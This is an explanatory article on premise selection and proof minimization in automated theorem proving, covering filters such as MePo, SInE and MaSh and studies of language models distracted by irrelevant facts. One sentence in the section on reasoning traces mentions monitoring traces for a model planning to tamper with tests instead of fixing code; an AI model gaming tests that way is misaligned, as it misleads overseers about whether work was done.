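# What premise selection and proof minimization teach about language-model reasoning

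## Formal proofs and reasoning traces

Premise selection is the task of predicting, before a statement has been proved, which of the many available facts will help prove it. Proof minimization is the task of shortening a finished proof, or removing premises from it, while keeping it valid. Researchers in automated theorem proving, the part of computer science concerned with programs that search for proofs, have worked on both tasks for decades. Language models now write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer, and the people who read, check and train on that text face the same questions of what a conclusion needs and what they can remove without losing it.

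### What a formal proof is

A formal proof is a finite list of statements. Each statement is either a premise (an axiom, a definition, an earlier theorem or an assumption) or follows from earlier statements in the list by a fixed rule of inference. The last statement is the goal. A typical rule is modus ponens, which derives "q" from "p" and "p implies q". Applying it requires only matching the form of the statements, not understanding what p and q mean, so a computer can check every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes that a person could in theory check a proof by hand, but that there are generally so many steps that software is needed.

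One small example will serve throughout. The goal is g, and there are six premises:

- a
- a implies b
- b implies g
- c
- c implies g
- d

The letters can stand for any statements at all. One proof of g uses three of the premises:

1. a (premise)
2. a implies b (premise)
3. b (from 1 and 2)
4. b implies g (premise)
5. g (from 3 and 4)

Another proof derives g from only two premises, c and "c implies g". A clumsy proof could also mention the premise d, but no proof of g needs it.

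A proof is also a directed graph. Each statement is a point, with an arrow to each later step that uses it. Steps can cite only earlier statements, so the arrows never form a loop, and following them backwards from the goal leads to the premises the proof used. For the five-line proof above, those are a, a implies b, and b implies g. A graph that combines both proofs has four arrows into g, from b, b implies g, c, and c implies g. The arrows must be grouped in pairs to show that either the first two statements or the last two are enough to derive g, and an ordinary list of arrows doesn't record that grouping.

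Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never makes a provable goal unprovable. In the example, g follows from c and c implies g. Adding d, a, or all four remaining premises leaves this short proof valid and unchanged. Even adding "not g" would leave g provable, though the premises would then contradict one another. The six premises have 64 possible subsets, and g follows from the 22 that contain all three premises of the longer proof or both premises of the shorter one.

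Removing premises has no such guarantee. g still follows if any single premise is removed from the full six, but not if a and c are both removed. So testing the premises one at a time against the full set cannot determine what g needs.

### Checkers, provers and hammers

A proof assistant is a program in which people and, lately, AI systems write proofs for the program to check. Lean, Isabelle and Mizar are three of the best known. In Lean, every proof has to pass a small trusted component called the kernel. A proof checker is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. A sound checker may still reject some valid proofs, but that is a less serious fault than accepting an invalid one. The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares checkers for Lean, ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept and then by how many valid ones they reject.

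Checking a proof takes little computation compared with finding one. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the official kernel checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 34 minutes, and the fastest alternative takes 63 seconds. Fast checking makes proof minimization practical, because one can delete part of a proof, rerun the checker, and get a definite answer about whether the proof still holds.

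Proof checkers do have bugs. The July 2026 release notes from Lean (2026) record a fix for a flaw that could let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of a false statement. The usual protection is to run several independently written checkers, in the hope that they do not share a bug. A newer protection is a checker that has been proved correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, the first Lean checker that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. That proof still assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent, and the compiler that builds con-leche could have bugs of its own. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people turned to con-leche to check it, as con-leche's creator recounts in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026).

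A checker certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line definition that compiles and looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also reports that of the 290 or so theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

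Unlike a checker, an automated theorem prover searches for a proof without human guidance. Vampire and E are long-standing examples. Their input languages are usually simpler than those of proof assistants, which is one reason for a third kind of tool, the hammer, that connects provers to proof assistants. The oldest and most widely used hammer is Isabelle's Sledgehammer. *MaSh*, by Kühlwein, Blanchette and colleagues, describes how it takes a goal, picks out facts that look relevant, translates the goal and facts into the provers' languages, and starts the provers. If one finds a proof, Sledgehammer trims the list of facts by rerunning the prover on subsets of it (a later section explains this minimization), then rebuilds the proof inside Isabelle. Nobody has to trust the prover or the translation, because at this last step Isabelle rejects a faulty proof caused by an error in either.

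In one of their examples, the filter picked 1,000 facts, and the prover E quickly found a proof that needs two of them. Given a list and a second list made by applying some function to every element of the first, the goal is to prove that reversing both lists and then pairing up their elements gives the same result as pairing first and then reversing. The two facts, ranked 4th and 16th, are that pairing and reversing can be done in either order when the lists have equal length, and that applying a function to every element of a list doesn't change its length.

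### Why a large library makes selection necessary

Hales counted nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib as of October 2026. By monotonicity, a prover given the entire library can in principle prove everything it could prove from a few well-chosen facts, but in practice it runs out of time. Many provers work by combining facts to derive new ones until they derive the goal. Thirty-two facts form 496 pairs, while two thousand form about two million, and each new fact can combine with all the others.

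In *Premise Selection for Mathematics by Corpus Analysis and Kernel Methods* (2011), Alama, Heskes and colleagues measured how the choice of premises affects automated proof search. They ran the theorem prover Vampire for ten seconds on each of 2,078 theorems from the Mizar library, in three versions that differed only in the premises supplied.

| Premises supplied | Average number per problem | Problems solved |
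|---|---|---|
| Everything earlier in the library | 1,976.5 | 548 (26.4%) |
| Facts chosen by an older rule of thumb | 74 | 1,023 (49.2%) |
| Minimized premises of the known proof | 31.5 | 1,105 (53.2%) |

The goals were the same in every row, and any proof available from the smallest set of premises was also available from the largest. Vampire had a relevance filter for the large version but solved only half as many goals. The bottom row depends on hindsight, because its premises come from a proof that a person had already written. No such list exists for a new conjecture, so a program has to predict it. Alama and colleagues define the premise selection problem as predicting which premises from a large stock are likely to be useful for automatically constructing a proof of a new conjecture.

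More recent figures from Lean show the same gap. In *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025) extracted 265,348 candidate premises from Lean's libraries and found that the proof of an average goal in their data used about twelve. On theorems held back from training, their hammer proved 16.9% with no library premises, 30.1% with premises chosen by a trained selector, and 41.0% with the premises of the human-written proof. Better premise selection could therefore raise the success rate by about eleven points. It could not help with most of the theorems, which the hammer failed to prove even with the human premises. Some of these needed forms of reasoning that the provers lack, such as induction, and for others the translation failed.

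Hammers had been useful well before this. In *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2012) tested their system on the 14,185 theorems of Flyspeck, the project behind the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. For each theorem, the system could use only earlier theorems and their proofs. It proved 39% of the 14,185 theorems within 30 seconds each, without human advice.

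Selecting too few facts is usually a worse mistake than selecting too many. Kühlwein and colleagues point out that leaving facts out helps a prover reach deeper proofs in the time it has, but makes fewer proofs possible. Sledgehammer handles this tradeoff by running the same prover several times, with as few as 50 facts in some runs and as many as 1,000 in others. Zhu and colleagues tuned their selector to miss as few relevant premises as possible, because an irrelevant premise hurts a hammer's performance much less than a missing important one.

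### Reasoning traces and how they differ

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. Traces have at least three uses. People read them, or have another model read them, to find the step where an answer went wrong. Developers train models on them, typically on traces that ended in correct answers. People also monitor them for bad conduct, such as signs that a model working on a programming task plans to tamper with the tests instead of fixing the code. Monitoring depends on faithfulness (covered in its own section below), which is the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the model's answer.

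All three uses raise the same questions as theorem proving. A reader looking for an error wants to know which earlier lines a suspicious line relies on, and whether any later line relies on it. Someone preparing training data wants to know which lines could be removed.

Suppose a model is given the six premises above and asked whether g holds. It might write: "We want g. Could d help? It doesn't connect to anything. From a we get b. But c is given as well, so g." The answer is right, and the text contains the outline of a formal proof. But the premises the trace mentions are d, a and c, and the proof it reaches uses only c from that list. The proof also needs the premise that c implies g, which the trace never states.

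Unlike a formal proof, a reasoning trace has no fixed rules for which steps are allowed. The word "so" may introduce a valid deduction, a calculation, a plausible guess or something the model recalls from training. The reader or a second model therefore has to judge whether one line follows from another.

Traces also leave steps unstated, as do formal proofs. Alama and colleagues found one Mizar article in which the proofs cited about five different facts each, on average, but relied on 53. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) maps 308,129 theorems, definitions and other entries in Lean's library, with 8.4 million links from each entry to the facts it uses. It reports that 74.2% of those links don't appear in the source text. One of its examples is the theorem that no natural number is less than itself. The written proof cites one earlier result, and Lean adds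 two more items that give the "less than" sign its meaning. Lean records these additions, so a complete list of premises exists for every theorem in the library. A trace has no such record, so someone has to reconstruct the missing steps, and two careful readers may do it differently.

A finished formal proof leaves out the abandoned attempts from the search that produced it, whereas a trace is closer to a record of the search. Automated provers also derive many facts they don't need, but they can record which facts each new one was derived from, and so can discard the unused ones once they reach the goal. A trace has no such record of dependencies. It may also contain retractions ("no, that's wrong"), which have no counterpart in a formal proof, where a line once derived stays derived. Treating every sentence of such a trace as a premise would often produce a contradictory set, from which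 every statement follows.

The most consequential difference is that a trace usually has no sound checker. A program can compare a numerical answer with the known one, or run a model's code against tests, but this checks only the result, not the steps. If the model's final output is a Lean proof, the kernel can check that proof, but not the trace that led to it. The nearest equivalent to deleting a premise and running the checker again is to delete a sentence from the trace and let the model continue from there. The continuation is sampled, so repeated runs may disagree. Model reasoning is also not monotonic. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a model's input can change its answer, whereas adding d to the premises cannot make g unprovable.

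## Relevance judged by shared vocabulary

The simplest way to guess which facts a proof will need is to compare their vocabulary with the goal's. A goal about reversing lists probably needs facts that mention lists or reversal, and not facts about prime numbers. A program can make this comparison without understanding the statements, by counting symbols, which are the names of functions (such as "reverse"), relations ("less than") and constants ("zero").

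Work on fast relevance tests goes back at least to *An Efficient Relevance Criterion for Mechanical Theorem Proving* (Plaisted, 1980), which presents algorithms for picking relevant statements from among tens or hundreds of thousands. The most obvious vocabulary test is to take every fact that shares a symbol with the goal, then every fact that shares a symbol with those, and so on. On the test collections in *Sine Qua Non for Large Theory Reasoning* (Hoder and Voronkov, 2011), this usually selected all or nearly all of the facts, mostly because very general relations such as "is a kind of" appear almost everywhere. Two widely used filters, MePo and SInE, limit this spread in different ways.

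### The Meng–Paulson filter

MePo, short for Meng–Paulson, was Sledgehammer's first relevance filter. Meng and Paulson (2007), in *Lightweight Relevance Filtering for Machine-Generated Resolution Problems*, describe several versions of it. The main one works in rounds:

1. Start a set of relevant symbols with the symbols of the goal.
2. Give each fact the score r/(r + i), where r is the number of its symbols that are in the set and i is the number that are not.
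3. Accept every fact whose score reaches a pass mark, and add all the symbols of those facts to the set.
4. Raise the pass mark and return to step 2. Stop when a round accepts nothing.

The pass mark p rises to p + (1 − p)/c after each round, where c is a constant. Meng and Paulson got their best results from a starting mark of 0.6 and c = 2.4, which gives marks of 0.60, 0.77 and 0.86 in the first three rounds. A fact that enters late, through symbols the goal doesn't contain, therefore has to match more closely.

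Suppose the goal is length(reverse(join(x, y))) = length(join(y, x)), where x and y are lists. Apart from variables and the equals sign, its symbols are "length", "reverse" and "join". The table shows how the filter would treat five facts.

| Fact | Its symbols | Round 1 (pass mark 0.60) | Round 2 (pass mark 0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list doesn't change its length | reverse, length | 2/2 = 1, accepted | |
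| Reversing a list twice gives back the list | reverse | 1/1 = 1, accepted | |
| The length of two joined lists is the sum of their lengths | length, join, plus | 2/3 = 0.67, accepted | |
| m + n = n + m | plus | 0/1 = 0, rejected | 1/1 = 1, accepted |
| Sorting a list doesn't change its length | sort, length | 1/2 = 0.50, rejected | 1/2 = 0.50, rejected |

A proof needs the first, third and fourth facts, and the filter selects all three. The fourth shares no symbol with the goal, but it is selected because the third fact added "plus" to the set. With a starting mark of 0.7, the filter would have rejected the third fact, "plus" would never have entered the set, and the filter would have missed the fourth fact too.

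A later refinement gives more weight to rare symbols, since sharing an unusual symbol is better evidence of relevance than sharing a common one. A relevant symbol that occurs n times in the problem counts as 1 + 2/log(n + 1) instead of 1. With natural logarithms, that is about 3.9 for a symbol that occurs once and 1.3 for one that occurs a thousand times. Irrelevant symbols still count as 1 each. Meng and Paulson first weighted these by rarity too, but consistently got poor results.

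Meng and Paulson tested the filter on 285 problems taken from Isabelle proofs. At the pass mark where Vampire's success rate peaked, the filter cut the average problem from 909 clauses (facts in the simple form that provers use) to 142. Judging by known proofs, it had removed a needed clause from 8% of the problems, though some of these may have had other proofs. Even so, three provers solved more filtered problems than unfiltered ones in nearly every test. Fifty extra clauses were enough to reduce the success rate, which Meng and Paulson had not expected, since provers generate hundreds of thousands of clauses as they run.

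The set of symbols can also grow too quickly. When Meng and Paulson gave the filter every theorem in Isabelle, some combinations of symbols let in many facts, whose symbols let in still more in the next round. They stopped this by capping the number of clauses accepted per round. The best cap was 40, 60 or 100, depending on the prover.

### Useful facts that the filter starves

The version of MePo that Kühlwein and colleagues describe has no pass mark. In each round it takes all the facts with perfect scores and some of the other top scorers, until it has as many as Sledgehammer asked for. Their example of its main weakness comes from a verification of security protocols. The goal is

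used [] ⊆ used evs

where evs is a list of events, [] is the empty list, and "used" gives the set of message parts in use after a list of events. In words, whatever was in use before anything happened is still in use after the events evs. A straightforward proof relies on four lemmas:

- used [] consists of the parts of every agent's initial state.
- Any part of an agent's initial state belongs to used evs.
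- If every member of A is a member of B, then A ⊆ B.
- Something belongs to a union of sets exactly when it belongs to one of them.

MePo ranked the first two lemmas 6,807th and 6,808th. Sledgehammer gives a prover around 1,000 facts at most, so no prover would have received them.

Both lemmas score low because few of their symbols occur in the goal. The first contains five symbols: "used", the empty list, "union", "parts" and "initial state". Only the first two occur in the goal, so by the plain formula it scores 2/5. The second contains "used", "member of", "parts" and "initial state", of which only "used" occurs in the goal, so it scores 1/4. Thousands of other facts score higher. Yet if either lemma had been accepted, the other would have been accepted too. Accepting the first would have made "parts" and "initial state" relevant and raised the second to 3/4, and accepting the second would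 have raised the first to 4/5.

Kühlwein and colleagues call this starvation. Each fact the filter accepts adds new symbols, which the filter then uses to select more facts, so it can select facts far from the goal while it misses useful ones one step away. MaSh, a filter that learns from earlier proofs, ranked all four lemmas among its first 45 facts.

MePo had already rejected the third lemma so often that Meng and Paulson forced its inclusion by hand, the only theorem they treated this way. The lemma expresses "subset" in terms of "member of", which a goal about subsets need not mention. Such facts are generally hard for a vocabulary test to select, because most of their symbols are new. Meng and Paulson tried automatically accepting the definition of every relevant symbol. This could help when they supplied few definitions, but it did harm when they supplied the whole library, because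 replacing a symbol with its definition prevents the prover from using theorems about that symbol.

### SInE and the rarest symbol

SInE, the Sumo Inference Engine, ignores a common symbol in any fact that also contains a rarer one. A symbol triggers a fact if it occurs in that fact and no other symbol there appears in fewer facts overall. SInE starts with the goal's symbols, selects the facts they trigger, adds those facts' symbols, and repeats. Hoder and Voronkov illustrate this with seven facts and the goal "beer is a kind of liquid".

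| Fact | Symbol that triggers it |
|---|---|
| If X is a kind of Y, and Y is a kind of Z, then X is a kind of Z | kind of |
| Petrol is a kind of liquid | petrol |
| Stone is not a kind of liquid | stone |
| Beverage is a kind of liquid | beverage |
| Beer is a kind of beverage | beverage |
| Guinness is a kind of beer | guinness |
| Pilsner is a kind of beer | pilsner |

The goal's symbols are "kind of", "beer" and "liquid". They trigger only the first fact, which isn't enough for a proof. "Beer" doesn't trigger "beer is a kind of beverage" because "beer" occurs in three facts, while "beverage" occurs in only two.

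Without the pilsner fact, "beer" occurs in two facts and ties with "beverage". "Beer" then triggers "beer is a kind of beverage", which makes "beverage" relevant, and "beverage" triggers "beverage is a kind of liquid". SInE selects exactly the three facts that the proof needs. Adding the pilsner fact cannot make the goal unprovable, but it can stop the filter from selecting those facts. So a sound prover with a filter in front of it is not monotonic in practice, even though the logic is.

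To make the filter less fragile, Hoder and Voronkov added a tolerance t. A symbol triggers a fact if it is at most t times as common as the rarest symbol in that fact. With t = 1.5, SInE selects the right three facts even with pilsner included. A second setting limits the number of rounds. On the largest problems from CYC, a knowledge base with over three million axioms, these two settings changed the average selection from 29 axioms at their strictest to about two million at their loosest. Vampire could solve 231 hard problems from the Mizar library, but 39 of them with only one of the round limits tried.

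SInE helped most on the largest problems. Hoder and Voronkov measured size in atoms, the elementary statements that make up the axioms. Vampire solved 721 problems with at least 10,000 atoms, 243 of them only with SInE and 64 only without it. It solved 50 problems with at least 1,280,000 atoms and needed SInE for all of them. At the 2009 world championship for automated provers, four of the seven entrants in the large-theory division used SInE, and they took the first four places.

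### Language models given irrelevant facts

Irrelevant premises slow a sound prover, but any proof the prover finds is still valid. They can also slow a language model, and they can lead it to a wrong answer.

Early tests of this, by Shi and colleagues (2023) and Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), added a single irrelevant statement to school arithmetic problems. In *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025) added groups of irrelevant facts that lead to conclusions of their own, and measured how many unnecessary steps the models took. Researchers often measure wasted reasoning by counting tokens, the words and word fragments a model writes, but an answer can be long because it includes unnecessary steps or because it describes necessary ones in too many words.

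They used verbalized logic programs to separate the two. A logic program is a set of given facts and rules of inference. Here the facts concern who has how many of what, and under a typical rule, if Ryan has 5 cats and Eleanor has 3 more than Ryan, then Eleanor has 8. "Verbalized" means that each possible statement comes with a list of English sentences that express it, and that no sentence expresses two different statements. Software can therefore translate a model's written solution back into formal statements and compare it with the shortest proof.

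The experiment began with 500 word problems whose shortest proofs took between 2 and 13 inference steps. Opedal and colleagues then made longer versions by adding one irrelevant fact, one group of irrelevant facts that leads to its own conclusion, or three such groups. They kept the original solution as the only shortest one. They also made control problems with the same number of facts, all of which the solution needs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the matching control's percentage in brackets.

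| Version of the problem | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 65.0 | 52.8 | 63.4 | 99.4 |
| One irrelevant fact | 60.8 (54.0) | 43.4 (48.4) | 62.2 (76.2) | 98.2 (98.4) |
| One irrelevant group | 52.6 (58.6) | 35.6 (40.2) | 58.7 (72.2) | 98.0 (98.6) |
| Three irrelevant groups | 41.0 (52.4) | 23.5 (30.6) | 50.1 (65.4) | 97.6 (98.6) |

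Llama lost 24 points with three irrelevant groups and 12.6 points on the controls, so length alone doesn't explain the larger drop. The controls also require more reasoning, because every added fact is part of the solution, but the models still did better on them in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was Llama with a single irrelevant fact.

DeepSeek-R1, by far the strongest of the four, lost only 1.8 points. It came out in January 2025 and models have improved greatly since, so the smaller models' large losses shouldn't be assumed to apply to current models.

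### Unnecessary steps in correct answers

A solution that reaches the correct answer may still contain a lot of irrelevant work. Opedal and colleagues define the efficiency of a proof as the number of statements in the shortest proof divided by the number in the model's proof. A model that writes twice as many statements as it needs has an efficiency of 50%. They ignore repeated statements and count only solutions with the right answer.

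One of their problems asks how many parrots Eddie has. The relevant facts all concern parrots and the irrelevant ones concern keys, packets and crayons, so a filter that looked only for the word "parrots" would have discarded every irrelevant fact. The shortest solution has ten lines. Llama's has seventeen, because Llama first used seven lines to work out how many keys Rahel has, how many packets Winnah has and how many crayons Imogene has. It then solved the parrot problem correctly. If each line counts as one statement, the efficiency of Llama's solution is 10/17, or about 59%.

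Opedal and colleagues also varied how much vocabulary the irrelevant facts shared with the question. For a question about how many telescopes Bernhard has, an irrelevant fact might mention someone else's telescopes, Bernhard's binoculars, or the telescopes of Bernhard's student. The next table gives average efficiency on problems with three irrelevant groups. It counts only the facts a model derived, leaving out any given facts it restated.

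| Model | No shared words | Same object | Same person | Same object, similar name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 50.3% | 63.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3% | 40.1% | 51.5% | 46.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 77.1% | 63.8% | 72.2% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4% | 67.7% | 77.3% | 67.8% |

The figures for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 are rougher, because those models didn't follow the required format and Opedal and colleagues could match only their arithmetic. When restated facts count too, Llama's efficiency falls from 60.2% with no shared words to 34.0% with both kinds of overlap. In both cases, its solutions contained about 85% of the statements in the shortest proof, so the drop comes mainly from statements outside that proof.

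The problems in the four columns differ only in the names and objects in the irrelevant facts, so the columns should be about equal if the models ignored vocabulary. Opedal and colleagues infer that the models use shared words as a rough guide to what is relevant, much as MePo does. MePo failed on the protocol goal because needed facts had too few shared symbols, while here unneeded facts with many shared words mislead the models and also lower their accuracy.

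DeepSeek-R1's results look more like a prover's. It answered 97.6% of these problems correctly, but when the irrelevant facts mentioned a shared object, about a third of the calculations in its correct solutions were not in the shortest proof. For a strong model on easy problems, irrelevant facts mostly add extra work, which a test that scores only final answers would not detect.

### Finding the needed axioms among many

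School arithmetic is easy for strong models, and the longest of those problems had only 30 given facts. In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) tested models on harder material, taken from ontologies, which are formal descriptions of how the concepts in a field relate. OWL is a standard language for writing them. The largest ontology in the study, Snomed CT, covers medical terms and has over 350,000 axioms.

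Each task gave a model a conclusion, such as that one medical concept is a special case of another, and a shuffled list of axioms. The model had to pick out the axioms that the conclusion needs, simplify them, and write a proof. The list contained a minimal sufficient set and noise, meaning axioms that belong to no minimal sufficient set for that conclusion. Yang and colleagues chose noise that was close in meaning to the conclusion, so a model couldn't easily dismiss it by topic. They then increased the noise and measured the performance of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

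| Noisy axioms per needed axiom | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the required format | 92.0% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 61.7% |
| Match with the needed axioms | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Valid individual steps | 92.3% | 93.9% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Fully correct proofs | 80.3% | 73.1% | 64.3% | 56.0% |

The last three rows cover only answers in the required format. "Match" is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of axioms in both the model's selection and the correct set, divided by the number in at least one of them. If the correct set has ten axioms and the model picks those ten plus two others, the match is 10/12, or 83%.

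Yang and colleagues report that noise reduced the match by about 47%. That figure counts every badly formatted answer as zero, so some of the fall may come from answers cut off at the model's 5,000-token limit. Among well-formatted answers, the match fell by about a fifth. The share of valid steps fell much less than the share of correct proofs, which suggests that noise impaired the model's choice of axioms more than its ability to draw a single inference. Writing the axioms in English instead of logical notation made little difference, with a match of 96.0% at the lowest noise level.

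### Relevance as an order of search

A filter like MePo selects the facts a prover receives only once, so the prover can't use a needed fact that the filter drops. A relevance estimate can instead set the order in which a prover explores the facts, so that a bad estimate delays the proof but doesn't make it impossible. *Aiming for the Goal with SInE* (2020) takes this approach by postponing facts that are more SInE rounds away from the goal, which helped a prover solve more problems.

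Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, taught language models to search in a similar way. A* is a classical algorithm for finding shortest paths. It gives each statement a priority f = w + h and always explores the statement with the lowest f next. In this study, w is the number of layers of inference needed to derive the statement, and h is an estimate of how many more are needed to reach the goal. If h is always zero, A* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores outwards evenly from the given facts.

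The researchers ran these searches on logic puzzles, wrote out the steps in English, and trained two small Llama models, with one billion and three billion parameters, to imitate them. Some searches used a perfect h, calculated from the known solution. Others used a rougher h, calculated from the rules that could lead towards the goal, without checking whether their other premises held. A second stage used reinforcement learning, which reinforces attempts that earn high rewards. An invalid proof always earned 0. One reward gave every valid proof 1, while others also depended on efficiency. In the A* versions, a valid proof earned half as much if the priorities of the statements it used added up to twice the total for A* itself. Because the puzzles are logic programs, a checker could verify every step.

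Before training, the small models proved almost nothing. After training, the three-billion-parameter model reached at best 93.5% accuracy and 97.5% efficiency on ProofWriter, a collection of fairly small puzzles. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model given worked examples but no special training, reached 79.6% and 94.3%. Rewarding correctness alone gave the highest accuracy on these puzzles, while rewards that included efficiency shortened the searches but lowered accuracy somewhat.

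On DeepRD, a collection with much more to search through, models that imitated the most efficient searches, those of A* with the perfect h, proved relatively few new goals, though they did so efficiently. Models that imitated Dijkstra's algorithm proved the most, even though its searches include many steps that the final proof doesn't use. The researchers suggest that the perfect h is hard to learn when there is so much to search, and they expect more training data to help.

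## Learning from past proofs which premises are useful

A learned selector compares the goal with statements that already have proofs and suggests the facts those proofs used, whereas a vocabulary test compares the wording of the goal with the wording of each fact. If many proofs about the lengths of lists have used m + n = n + m, a learned selector can suggest that fact for a new goal about lengths, although the fact mentions neither lists nor length. Kühlwein and colleagues state the underlying assumption that facts with similar features are likely to have similar proofs. A feature can be a symbol, a nested combination of symbols (such as "length" applied to "reverse"), a type, or the part of the library a fact comes from.

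### How MaSh scores a fact

MaSh, Sledgehammer's learning filter, uses naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that needs only counts. For each fact, MaSh counts the known proofs that use it; call this number P. For each feature j, it also counts how many of those P proofs prove a statement with that feature; call this pⱼ. The fact's score for a new goal is

ln P + Σ wⱼ ln(π pⱼ / P) + Σ wⱼ σ

The first sum covers the goal's features with pⱼ above zero, and the second covers those with pⱼ equal to zero. The weight of feature j is wⱼ, and π = 10 and σ = −15 are constants that worked well in experiments (π is a label here, not 3.14).

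Blanchette, Greenaway and colleagues derive a later version of this score from Bayes's rule in *A Learning-Based Fact Selector for Isabelle/HOL*. The probability that a proof of the goal uses the fact is proportional to the share of all proofs that use it, multiplied by one factor for each feature of the goal. For a known feature, the factor is pⱼ/P, the share of the fact's past uses that helped prove statements with that feature. Multiplying the factors treats the features as independent, which is naive because a statement about reversal is more likely than others to mention length too. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Because π is 10, a feature counts in a fact's favour if it was present in more than a tenth of the fact's past uses. The constant σ replaces the logarithm of zero, which would permanently rule out a fact because of one new combination of fact and feature.

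MaSh also treats each fact as a proof of itself, with a weight of 20, so P and the counts for the fact's own features start at 20. A fact that no proof has used yet can therefore still score well for a goal that resembles it.

The table shows the scores of two facts for the previous section's example goal, length(reverse(join(x, y))) = length(join(y, x)). The counts are invented, and each of the three features has a weight of 1.

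| | m + n = n + m | Reversing a list twice gives back the list |
|---|---|---|
| P | 200 | 25 |
| pⱼ for "length" | 60 | 0 |
| pⱼ for "reverse" | 10 | 25 |
| pⱼ for "join" | 40 | 1 |
| ln P | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Term for "length" | ln(600/200) = 1.1 | −15 |
| Term for "reverse" | ln(100/200) = −0.7 | ln(250/25) = 2.3 |
| Term for "join" | ln(400/200) = 0.7 | ln(10/25) = −0.9 |
| Score | 6.4 | −10.4 |

MePo's first round ranked these two facts in the opposite order, although of the two, the proof needs only the one about addition. MaSh actually gives a constant such as "length" a weight of 16, which would change the scores to 22.9 and −214.6 but not their order.

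The later version weights each feature by its rarity, so a feature present in every fact has no effect. It also adds a small penalty when a fact's past uses share features that the goal lacks. A second method, k nearest neighbours, works alongside naive Bayes. It finds the k facts most similar to the goal and raises the score of each fact used in their proofs. It divides each increase by the number of facts in the proof, so a fact from a short proof gains more than one from a long proof.

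### New facts, and why two filters beat one

A method that relies on past use has little evidence about new facts. MaSh may not yet have learned the facts a user has added since last running Sledgehammer, and the next proof often needs them. Kühlwein and colleagues therefore added a proximity filter, which ranks facts by how close they are to the goal in the formalization's text. They convert each fact's MaSh and proximity ranks into rough probabilities that a successful proof will use it, then average the two with a weight of 0.8 for MaSh and 0.2 for proximity.

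MeSh combines this improved MaSh with MePo in the same way, with equal weights. The probabilities fall steeply with rank, so a high rank from either filter is usually enough for a fact to be selected. First place counts for about 15 times as much as 50th, so a fact ranked 1st by one filter and 50th by the other gets about eight times the score of a fact ranked 50th by both. If MeSh averaged the ranks instead, a fact ranked 1st and 50th would tie with one ranked 25th or 26th by both.

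MeSh combines two filters, MePo and MaSh, that tend to miss different facts. MePo needs no past proofs and does best when the goal contains rare symbols, but it can miss a useful fact whose other symbols don't appear in the goal. MaSh can find such a fact if similar proofs have used it. It is weaker when there is little to learn from, as in the 2013 tests on Judgment Day, a collection of goals from fairly small Isabelle theories. Together, the provers solved 65.6% of those goals with MePo, 63.0% with MaSh and 69.8% with MeSh. With the later version of MaSh, they solved 801, 885 and 919 of 1,230 goals, respectively.

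On 4,896 lemmas from larger formalizations, Blanchette and colleagues found a clearer advantage for learning. MePo's success rate peaked at 38.9% with 724 facts per problem, while MaSh's peaked at 48.2% with 181. MeSh did slightly better than MaSh.

### Polluted records of use

A learned selector depends on the record of which facts each proof used, and that record can be misleading. One cause is decision procedures, which are programs that can settle any statement of a certain kind by a fixed method. Isabelle's procedure for Presburger arithmetic, which deals with addition and comparison of whole numbers, routinely adds over 200 facts to a proof's record, even though the person who wrote the proof may have called it only once. Most of these facts belong to the procedure's internal workings. If MaSh learned from such proofs, it would raise the counts of all these facts and suggest them for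 similar goals, where they would crowd out better ones.

MaSh ignores every proof that cites more than 20 facts. This rule is crude because it also discards long proofs in which every fact mattered. The nearest-neighbour method limits the influence of long proofs more gently, by dividing a proof's votes by its length.

Records of past proofs also contain many basic laws of logic, since almost every proof relies on them. MaSh removes facts that contain only logical symbols. Zhu and colleagues, who built LeanHammer, instead used a list of 479 basic logic theorems that their selector must never suggest.

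Provers can list facts that a proof doesn't need. Blanchette and colleagues logged how 23 people used Sledgehammer while verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. The proofs Sledgehammer found cited fewer than ten facts on average for most users, but over 40 for two of them. Blanchette and colleagues traced the high averages to one prover, E-SInE, whose output listed unneeded facts. Replacing such a list with a minimized one gives better training data, as a later section explains.

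Records can also leave out facts that mattered. In Lean, a proof may replace a term with its definition, and the finished proof object need not mention that definition. Zhu and colleagues collect these definitions from the written proof and add them to the record.

### Learning with vectors

Neural selectors replace the counts with vectors. A network called an encoder turns the text of a statement into a list of numbers, its embedding. The smallest of Zhu and colleagues' three encoders produces 384 numbers. The selector compares the goal's embedding with each fact's by cosine similarity and returns the k facts with the highest similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The selector can compute the library's embeddings in advance, so a new goal needs only one pass through the network.

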